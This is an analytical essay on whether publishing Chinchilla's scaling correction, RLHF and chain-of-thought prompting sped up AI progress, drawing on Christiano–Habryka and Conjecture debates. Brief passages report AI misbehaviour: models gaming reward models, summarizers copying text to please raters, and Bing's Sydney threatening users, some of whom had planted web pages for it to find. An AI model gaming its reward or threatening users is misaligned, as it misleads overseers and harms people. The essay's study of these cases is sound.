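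On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent, compared with 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3. Forecasters had predicted in 2021 that the best score would reach 63.4 by June 2023. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another broad collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent to Gopher's 54.4 and did worse on only four. Running a transformer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, also needs a quarter of the compute for the same work.

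Some of the improvement came from other changes. DeepMind used a newer optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and stored the parameters more precisely during training, and these changes also improved results in smaller tests. In a cleaner comparison using only 10²¹ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of 2.80 billion parameters, close to the size their rule recommended, and one of 4.74 billion, close to the size OpenAI's rule recommended. They kept the batch size, learning rate and proportions of the network the same, and the smaller model ended with the lower loss.

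### What the error cost

Other large models of the period were as unbalanced as GPT-3. The last column of this table applies the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to each model's compute.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Best size (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 51 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | 300 | 1.7 | 52 |
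| LaMDA | Google | 137 | 168 | 1.2 | 34 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 65 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | NVIDIA and Microsoft | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 85 |

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) says that OpenAI's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. But the developers did not follow the rule exactly. Extended to GPT-3's compute budget, the rule as DeepMind applied it recommends about 310 billion parameters, and for Gopher's, well over 400 billion. Several of these models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, the amount OpenAI had used, so rivals seem to have copied GPT-3 itself at least as much as the rule.

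The corrected formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute was wasted. It predicts a loss of about 2.01 for GPT-3. A model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens, would reach the same loss with about 60 per cent of the compute. Gopher's loss could be reached with about half the compute used to train it, and Megatron-Turing NLG's with about a third. The true waste may have been larger, because the formula is least accurate for models trained on very few tokens per parameter, and the five models it fits worst had higher losses than it predicts. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, these savings equal two to five months of progress.

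Rivals might not have done better without OpenAI's advice. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that hardware limits usually led researchers to train smaller models for longer than was efficient. A developer that relied on Baidu's 2017 results would have made the opposite mistake to OpenAI's, increasing its training text faster than its model size. OpenAI also followed its own advice, so it gained no advantage from its rivals' error.

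The oversized models made it harder for newcomers to compete. Anyone who thought matching GPT-3 took 175 billion parameters needed enough chips to hold such a model in memory, and software to split it across them. Meta finished OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, two months before DeepMind published the correction.

### Where the mistake came from

DeepMind blamed OpenAI's learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the parameters, and developers usually raise it gradually at the start (warmup) and lower it towards the end. OpenAI had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. For shorter runs, it used the losses from partway through that schedule, before the rate had come down, which made shorter training look less effective than it could be.

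Two studies in 2024 found that this mattered little. Porian and colleagues trained models of up to 901 million parameters, reproduced OpenAI's result, and then changed one thing at a time. These are their results on one of two datasets:

| Change | Power for model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute in the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
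| Lower the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 |
| Keep the rate constant, but tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.50 |

(OpenAI's own measurements gave 0.88, which it reduced to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes in each training step.)

The final layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10 per cent for the largest models in the study and 90 per cent for the smallest, so small models appeared to need much less compute than they did. The warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best training run for many small models, so they had to use extra text to complete it. This inflated the amount of text needed at small compute budgets and made the need for text appear to grow more slowly as budgets rose. The batches were also too large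 for small models, which got only a few hundred training steps.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024), the other study, attributes most of the error to how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI had excluded the parameters that represent the vocabulary and word positions, because the trend lines were tidier without them. Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate a study with OpenAI's range of model sizes and its way of counting, and got a power of 0.74 to 0.78. They did not identify the warmup problem, so the two studies disagree on how much each fault contributed. Both studies trace the error to small models, where the excluded parameters are a large share of the total. Many of OpenAI's runs used models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

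### Who gains from a cheaper method

A method that saves compute helps followers and leaders in different ways. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. Suppose a capability requires a $30 million training run, and three developers can spend $100 million, $12 million and $1 million. A new method then cuts the necessary compute to a third, so the run costs $10 million. The developer with $12 million can now afford the capability, which is the access effect, though the one with $1 million still can't. The developer with $100 million could already afford it, but can now train a model that would have cost $300 million, which is the performance effect.

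On this account, publishing an efficient method lets other developers reach existing capabilities while the biggest spender reaches new ones and can stay ahead. The lead shrinks if the field hits what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, where a better model is no longer much more useful. Their basic model assumes that everyone gets the new method at once, which is roughly what happens when a method is published. If the leader discovers the method and keeps it secret, only the leader gets the performance effect.

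DeepMind's rule favoured the leading developers because it saved more compute at larger budgets, where the old rule was less accurate. It also made large collections of text more valuable, since a developer with Gopher's budget now needed 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. But smaller developers gained too, because they learned that they could match GPT-3 with a much smaller model. Pilz and colleagues report that a company called Mosaic claimed in 2022 to have achieved GPT-3's performance for a tenth of its price. Better allocation can explain only part of that fall. An abstract of *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (Cottier, 2022) also credits cheaper chips and open-source software.

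### How Meta used the rule

Compute-optimal training limits the compute needed to train a model but ignores the compute needed to run it. A developer that expects heavy use of a model can make it smaller than the rule recommends and train it for longer. Meta did this with LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that it released to researchers in February 2023. It trained the largest model on 1.4 trillion tokens, close to DeepMind's recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, but the smallest on 1 trillion, or about 150 tokens per parameter.

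By the corrected formula, a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens would have matched the smallest LLaMA's loss with about 30 per cent less training compute. But the larger model would have taken more than twice as much compute to run, so the smaller one uses less in total after processing about 700 billion tokens. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta could use DeepMind's result to estimate how much extra training compute it was spending on a model that more people could afford to run. It has since trained on far more data relative to model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

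### Whether anyone else already knew

There is no public evidence that another laboratory found the better rule before DeepMind published it, and the models released around that time suggest that most had not. NVIDIA and Microsoft described their 530-billion-parameter model in January 2022. Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April, too soon after DeepMind's paper for Google to have planned the model around it. By DeepMind's figures, a model of about that size needs about 11 trillion training tokens, far more than anyone was using. OpenAI's researchers had repeated the mistake in October 2020, when they extended their scaling laws beyond text and again found a power of about 0.73. OpenAI may have discovered the problem later and kept quiet about it.

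The original paper contained clues to the error. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that avoiding overfitting would require the amount of text to grow as C^0.54, twice the exponent in their own rule, but they expected the conflict to matter only at much larger scales. They also noted that Baidu's figures differed from theirs.

Checking the rule would have taken little compute. Each of the simpler experiments by Porian and colleagues took 1.54 × 10²⁰ operations, about one two-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, although they already knew what answer to look for. The faults in OpenAI's method also matter less in larger models, so a laboratory that repeated the measurements at a larger scale would probably have come closer to the right answer by accident. But 26 months passed between the two papers, and in that time several companies spent millions of dollars on models that a better rule would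 have improved.

It seems reasonable to guess that, without publication, other labs would have taken six months to a year longer to find the method. The method was worth two to five months in training compute, which is less than even the shortest likely delay, so publication probably brought the frontier forward by no more than two to five months. The method also reduced running costs, which may have been worth more to companies with products to sell.

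## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the arrival of ChatGPT

By 2022 several companies could train a model like GPT-3, but few people outside the field used one. A pre-trained model continues a text in whatever way seems likely, so someone who types a question may get back a list of similar questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) corrects much of this behavior. OpenAI researchers who were worried about the risks of AI developed the method with colleagues at DeepMind, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Critics say that by developing RLHF, these researchers sped up the AI race they feared.

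### How RLHF works

The first step in training InstructGPT was supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI collected good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which contractors had written, and trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. Ouyang and colleagues then had the model write four to nine answers to each prompt in a new set, and a rater ranked them, so one ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

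A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It reads a prompt x and an answer y and gives the answer a score, r(x, y). If the rater preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the scores into a probability that the rater prefers y₁. If y₁ scores one point more than y₂, that probability is 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. If y₁ scores one point less, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the reward model to raise y₁'s score and lower y₂'s. Christiano and colleagues likened the scores to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

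In the last stage, the language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. People don't have to read these answers, so a limited number of rankings can guide training on many more.

But the reward model is only a rough copy of the raters' taste, and a language model trained hard against it will find answers that score well and read badly. The training reward therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

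R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. If the reward model scores that answer at 2, its net reward is about 1.7. When Ziegler and colleagues let a model move further from its original probabilities, it scored higher but wrote less natural text.

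### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

The 2017 paper was about tasks in which people can recognize good behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and spent three to five seconds on each pair. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a new behaviour of this kind.

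Paul Christiano wanted to try the method on language immediately. He later recalled that Alec Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017, before the transformer came out, but that it didn't look promising enough to scale up. The prototype used LSTMs, so OpenAI's work on RLHF for language also had to wait for a better network.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 using human comparisons of its outputs. A few thousand comparisons were enough to change the model's style, but models trained to summarize with 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the original text. The researchers suspected that some raters had treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, the models had learned to do what the raters rewarded.

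The next team supervised its raters much more closely, with detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained with supervised fine-tuning only, the figure was 43 per cent. Some of the RLHF model's advantage came from its longer summaries. OpenAI had released code and some of its ratings in 2019, and it now published the 64,832 comparisons behind this work.

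InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to the prompts OpenAI's customers wrote. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3.

RLHF made GPT-3 much more pleasant to use without making it comparably more capable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated the gains from published ratings. Supervised fine-tuning raised raters' preference by more than a 30-fold increase in training compute would have, and RLHF then raised it by more than a further 130-fold increase would have. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 130-fold gain equals about 22 months of progress. That is not a credible measure of progress,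 because RLHF trains a model to win the same ratings that were used to measure the gain. Davidson and colleagues called the measure overly optimistic and noted little or no improvement on many standard tests.

### The charge and Christiano's defence

OpenAI's researchers presented this as safety work. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to do what people intend, using a method with few side effects, because developers might not adopt one that made models worse at other things. But a method that companies adopt willingly probably also helps them sell their products. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was at the time a better investment than training larger models.

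Christiano defended the work in January 2023. Before 2017, he wrote, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in how such training might eventually fail. He wanted to get past that objection and on to harder problems, such as how people can judge work they don't fully understand. Several proposals for solving those problems use the same components as RLHF. He also thought avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, in which people would underestimate AI for a while and then catch up abruptly.

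Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, disagreed. He said he had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. As he remembered it, Christiano had doubted this because companies would already have been working on RLHF if it mattered so much commercially. Habryka also complained that people had defended their RLHF research by saying that others probably wouldn't do it.

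Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to do it, and that doing it earlier was valuable because researchers could then start on the next problem. That is a reasonable answer, but the same reasoning applies to the harm. If his team brought the safety benefits forward by a year, it may also have brought commercial use forward by up to a year.

He conceded that the benefits had come slowly. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models like GPT-3, and he had misjudged the necessary model size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on other things while they waited for someone else to develop RLHF. He thought the better criticism of people like him was that they had helped train language models at all.

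### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Habryka called RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano pointed out that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since 2020. He thought three other things mattered more than RLHF: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation, anyone could easily try it, and most people had not noticed how good language models had become. In his view, supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

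The closest thing to a test compares two OpenAI models from 2022. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that text-davinci-002 had supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on the model's own highly rated answers, while text-davinci-003 had full RLHF. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 only days before ChatGPT. Christiano saw side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another participant found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

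This comparison is inconclusive because OpenAI may have changed the training data between the two models, and ChatGPT also had special training for dialogue. OpenAI also used human ratings to choose which model answers text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate. The comparison therefore gives a rough idea of what the reward model and PPO added, but little evidence of how a chatbot would have done without any human ratings.

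In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot known internally as Sydney to its Bing search engine, and Sydney insulted and threatened some users. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the choice between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF determined whether a company could sell the product. Christiano's side replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, which neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's LaMDA did, although both lacked RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Sydney with far worse failures than ChatGPT's.

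Sydney is weak evidence because the inference relies on a guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. But the episode exposed a gap in Christiano's argument, which is that side-by-side comparisons on ordinary requests measure the quality of the typical answer, while a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about the worst answers. RLHF may help more with the worst answers, because raters can penalize them, whereas supervised fine-tuning only shows the model good ones.

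### Who else had RLHF

Habryka said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own system for RLHF, apart from Anthropic, which had many former OpenAI staff. He overlooked DeepMind, which in September 2022 described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF but not released. Like Anthropic, though, DeepMind isn't an independent case. The 2017 paper had six authors, three of whom worked at DeepMind, including Shane Legg, one of its founders. Geoffrey Irving had also led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language before he moved to DeepMind.

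Smaller groups came closer to developing the method independently. Ziegler and colleagues cited earlier work that used human ratings as rewards for translation and dialogue, and a 2019 study by Böhm and others that trained a summarizer in much the same way as OpenAI did. All of this work came after the 2017 paper, so it can't show what would have happened without that paper, but it does show that people outside OpenAI were applying the idea to language before OpenAI had published its own results on language.

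There seems to be no public example before ChatGPT of a laboratory without such ties using RLHF on a large general-purpose model. Habryka took this as a sign that RLHF might have come much later without OpenAI's safety team. He wasn't persuaded that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have used it anyway, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully against it. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have dropped it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

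The basic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback had been public for more than five years when ChatGPT appeared, and code for using it on language models had been public for three. Most companies that could have used either did not. As with Baidu's scaling results, the papers had little visible effect on competitors until someone showed that the method was commercially valuable.

### From $10 billion to weeks

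ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December and opened a rival chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January, but the press had reported talks on further funding in October, so ChatGPT can't have been the only reason for it.

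Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to $10 billion in extra investment, and he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he saw the UBS figure. Christiano at first called $10 billion unreasonable. He asked how much investment there was in total, and Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, most of it inside companies like Google and Microsoft. Habryka thought new products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation in investment, so his $10 billion estimate attributed 8 to 20 per cent of that to ChatGPT.

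On this base, $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano said he would probably accept that. He also withdrew part of his objection after correcting his argument about variance. The remaining disagreement was over how much the money would speed up progress. If progress were proportional to spending, the increase would add 1.0 to 2.6 weeks of progress in a year. Christiano guessed that a lasting rise in investment would speed up progress by one to two weeks, and a rise in a single year by less than a week. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he thought that not releasing it would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

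Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly into building advanced AI than most AI spending, and so would count for three to five times as much. He had little evidence for this multiplier and said he was very unsure of it. Applying it to Christiano's one to two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race and from an expectation that the extra investment would attract more.

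The base is doubtful too. One commenter calculated that a big technology company spending $50 billion a year on AI would need about 55,000 people working on it, a large share of its staff. He thought $50 billion was closer to the total for all the major companies. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives a base of $150 billion, of which $10 billion is nearly 7 per cent. But a smaller industry also makes it harder to believe that one product brought in $10 billion.

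Christiano's estimate for his own work was much lower. His wild guess was that his part in RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days. They are also consistent with his estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT, since ChatGPT depended on many other people's work and on OpenAI's decision to release it.

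Habryka worried at least as much about the number of competitors. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and thought their rivalry would make regulation harder. Another participant replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, and that a sudden run of impressive products might make the public want regulation.

### What has replaced RLHF

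Since 2023, developers have found several ways to avoid parts of RLHF. The most important is direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced that year. It removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. For the penalized reward R above, the best possible model satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. The developer can therefore put the rest into the reward model's loss and train the language model directly on the raters' choices:

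loss = −log σ(β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])

Meta used reward models and PPO for the chat version of Llama 2 in 2023, but chose DPO for Llama 3 in 2024. So the reinforcement learning in RLHF turned out to be replaceable, as Christiano had suggested, though DPO still needs human comparisons. Its inventors derived it from the RLHF objective, so it might not have arrived so soon without the earlier papers.

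Supervised fine-tuning has also done better than Habryka expected. In 2023 Meta researchers created LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People liked its answers at least as much as text-davinci-003's in 65 per cent of comparisons. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from detailed answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. But Orca depended on imitating better models, which had themselves been trained with RLHF. These results support Christiano's claim that a good chatbot was possible without RLHF, but they don't show that a company would have risked releasing one to millions of people in 2022.

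### The method and the product

OpenAI could have used RLHF and released ChatGPT on the same day without publishing its language papers, and investors, Google and Microsoft would have had the same reasons to respond. Nearly all of the 1 to 4 weeks, or 8 to 16, therefore comes from the product's release. Part of it is also attributable to the research that made the product possible, but very little to the papers.

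The papers mattered more to companies that wanted to follow. Ouyang and colleagues explained, for example, that a 6-billion-parameter reward model was enough, that training a larger one could be unstable, and that mixing some ordinary pre-training text into the last stage prevented most of the damage to other skills. Without the paper, a company starting from nothing in December 2022 might have needed a few extra months to work this out. Anthropic and DeepMind already knew how to do RLHF, so companies further behind benefited most. Even if OpenAI had withheld its papers, anyone with access to its models could have collected their answers and trained a smaller model to imitate them.

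## Chain-of-thought prompting and the path to reasoning models

Unlike RLHF, chain-of-thought prompting needs no further training, so anyone with access to a large enough model could use it as soon as they heard of it. Some users of GPT-3 had discovered it by July 2020, eighteen months before Google's researchers published it. In 2023 Conjecture and Paul Christiano argued over whether that gap had slowed AI progress. The technique has since become much more important. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering.

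### One problem, with and without steps

Wei and colleagues asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. They first put an example problem about someone buying tennis balls before the question, with only its final answer, and the model answered 27. When they added the working to the example, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

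A transformer does a limited amount of calculation for each token. If it has to answer at once, it must do both sums in a single pass through its layers. If it writes down the 3 first, it can read that number back and only has to add 6. The technique is free to copy, but each answer costs more because the extra tokens take extra compute.

A model can also make a mistake at each step. *NN Inner Monologue*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, offers a simple model in which a language model that gets each step right with probability p gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. Over five steps, a model that is 90 per cent reliable at each step answers correctly 59 per cent of the time, and one that is 99 per cent reliable answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. Writing out the steps therefore helps much more once a model is fairly reliable at each one.

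### What Google's team measured

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models on maths word problems, commonsense questions and simple puzzles. Of the five sets of word problems, the full-sized GPT-3 and PaLM gained most on GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Solved, answer only (per cent) | Solved, with steps (per cent) |
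|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smaller version | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| PaLM, smallest version | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| UL2 (Google) | 20 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM, middle version | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The largest PaLM narrowly beat the previous record of 55 per cent, which belonged to a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for such problems and paired with a second model to check its answers. (These figures come from a revised version of the paper, since Google did not announce PaLM until April 2022.)

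Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with chain-of-thought prompting because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Wei and colleagues said the technique starts to help at around 100 billion parameters, but that threshold looks too high, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score with it.

That model, using steps, also beat the full-sized PaLM answering directly. On this test, adding a few lines of text to the prompt raised the score more than making the model nearly nine times larger. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a ninefold gain equals about ten months of progress. But this estimate applies only to problems with several steps. GPT-3 did slightly worse with steps on the easiest word problems, and its score on a set of commonsense questions fell from 79.5 to 73.5 per cent.

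To use the method, a reader needed the idea more than the exact wording of the prompts. When three members of the team each wrote their own reasoning for the same examples, LaMDA solved between 14 and 18 per cent of the GSM8K problems. It still solved about 13 per cent when crowd workers with no background in machine learning wrote the solutions. Wording mattered more on some tasks. Two members of the team failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

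### The discoveries before 2022

According to Gwern, early users of OpenAI's API and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were the first to discover chain-of-thought prompting. In July 2020 they noticed that GPT-3 failed at simple multiplication but could often do it if they wrote a scene in which a fictional character worked through the problem step by step. Gwern described the trick on a page about GPT-3, and enthusiasts discussed it widely. Volunteers at EleutherAI and several academic groups later rediscovered it.

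Christiano, who was at OpenAI at the time, recalls in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that people there had discussed chain-of-thought prompting before they trained GPT-3. He says that outsiders independently found it several times within two months of the model's release. There is also public evidence of the idea from 2016, when he discussed a training scheme in which models solve harder problems by using chains of thought and splitting up tasks.

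Meanwhile, researchers were training models to show their working. In October 2021, OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of thousands of math problems with written solutions, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on it. About a month later, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained Google's models to use a "scratchpad" for intermediate results (*Show Your Work*, 2021). To add 29 and 57, the model would first add 9 and 7, write 6 and carry 1, then add 2, 5 and the carried 1.

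Nye and colleagues also tried this without training. They gave a 137-billion-parameter model four examples of how to evaluate a polynomial, and its accuracy rose from 8.8 per cent without a scratchpad to 20.1 per cent with one. So prompting with worked steps had been published two months before the paper by Wei and colleagues, who extended it to ordinary language and a much wider range of tasks. Academic accounts such as *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credit Wei's team with chain-of-thought prompting and treat the scratchpad as a forerunner.

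The two papers are not independent discoveries. Maarten Bosma of Google co-wrote both, and Wei's team thanked four of Bosma's scratchpad co-authors for discussions. The 2020 discoveries are better evidence that others would have found the technique, because they came from people with no connection to that group.

### Why a free technique spread slowly

Few people could have used chain-of-thought prompting in 2020. GPT-3 was the only public model large enough, and OpenAI gave people access to its API gradually. A researcher who tried the same prompt on GPT-2 would probably have concluded that it didn't work. Christiano says the idea failed to spread partly because access was limited and partly because it did not yet work very well.

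The form of the discovery probably held it back too. A transcript of a game in which GPT-3 multiplies two numbers correctly doesn't show how often the model fails or whether the technique works on other problems. Wei and colleagues supplied that evidence, named the technique, and provided a prompt that anyone could test. Google then publicized the result. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* announced the company's largest model, which achieved some of its most impressive results with chain-of-thought prompting. In May, Wei and Zhou (2022) explained the technique on the company's research blog in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*.

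### Conjecture against Christiano

Conjecture's researchers used this history to argue that revealing what existing models can do speeds up AI progress. By their account, a small circle around AI Dungeon knew about chain-of-thought prompting a few years before the wider field did. Once it became public, laboratories began fine-tuning models to write chains of thought, which made the models significantly more capable. The researchers concluded that the delay between discovery and publication had drastically slowed progress.

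Christiano doubted that the idea came from AI Dungeon. He thought asking for steps was what people naturally try when they want a model to do maths. He said that staff at the laboratories had discussed it many times, and that it became popular around the time of PaLM because PaLM was a big and capable model. He put the effect of the delay on AI timelines at almost zero, and thought any effect came through investment. He also asked what large gain anyone had got from fine-tuning on chains of thought, since it was not part of ChatGPT or the best-known programming models.

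Conjecture named PaLM as an example, but it is a weak example of fine-tuning because the results in Google's announcement came from prompting. Conjecture also said that prompting alone made models more useful for a developer's own research, and that more impressive models attract more investment.

The gap was eighteen months, which is also shorter than Conjecture suggested. Conjecture's researchers had heard from several sources that people had kept the idea from spreading, but this is hard to reconcile with Gwern's record of open discussion. If enthusiasts were discussing the idea freely, the laboratories could have learned about it at any time.

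LaMDA's results help to test Christiano's claim that models were not ready, because Google had LaMDA by 2021. Even with chain-of-thought prompting, it failed six out of seven GSM8K problems, which supports his claim. But it did much better on simpler puzzles. The prompting raised its accuracy at working out whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it from 49 per cent, no better than chance, to almost 100. Its accuracy at joining the last letters of two names rose from 6 to 78 per cent. Google could have published a striking paper about these gains in 2021, so weak models can't explain the whole delay.

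Even so, few readers could have used an earlier paper. In July 2020 they would have been mainly OpenAI, which already knew the idea, and customers with access to GPT-3, since most other models of this size came later. Christiano's estimate of almost zero may be too low for products that needed multi-step reasoning, but it fits the evidence better than a drastic slowdown does.

His question about fine-tuning looks weaker in hindsight. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), every large reasoning model is trained to produce a chain of thought to improve its performance. Conjecture was right that training on chains of thought could matter a great deal. But o1 came more than two and a half years after the paper by Wei and colleagues, so publishing the prompt was not enough to bring such models quickly.

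### Training on a model's own reasoning

The first step from prompting to training came within two months. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on its own reasoning, because paying people to write thousands of solutions is expensive. The researchers showed the model ten worked examples, had it reason through thousands of questions, and kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. They then fine-tuned the original model on everything they had kept and repeated the process with the improved model.

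Leaving out the hints, this approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction in which training should move the model is

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x) ]

Here x is the question, r the model's reasoning, ŷ its answer and y the correct answer. The term 1(ŷ = y) is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. Wrong answers therefore contribute nothing to training, which makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely without anyone having to judge the quality of that reasoning.

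Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On a set of commonsense questions, it scored about 37 per cent with prompting alone, 60 per cent after fine-tuning on answers without reasoning, and 72.5 per cent with STaR. A fine-tuned model 30 times the size scored 73.0 per cent. Models as small as GPT-J had gained little or nothing from chain-of-thought prompting on maths, so training made step-by-step reasoning useful to developers who could not afford larger models.

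STaR drew directly on the earlier papers. It took its ten examples for the commonsense questions from Wei's team, with small corrections, and its format for addition from the scratchpad paper. Yuhuai Wu, one of its two lead authors, had also discussed chain-of-thought prompting with Wei's team. STaR's training loop came instead from expert iteration, an older reinforcement-learning method in which a program learns from its own best attempts.

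### What OpenAI withheld and DeepSeek published

OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024 and published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths exam for school students. In one, accuracy rose from roughly a third to two thirds as OpenAI used about 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. In the other, it rose from roughly 20 to 80 per cent as the model used about 100 times as much compute to think before answering. OpenAI left the actual amounts of compute off the charts and did not explain how it had trained the model. It also hid the full chains of thought from users, partly to keep a competitive advantage.

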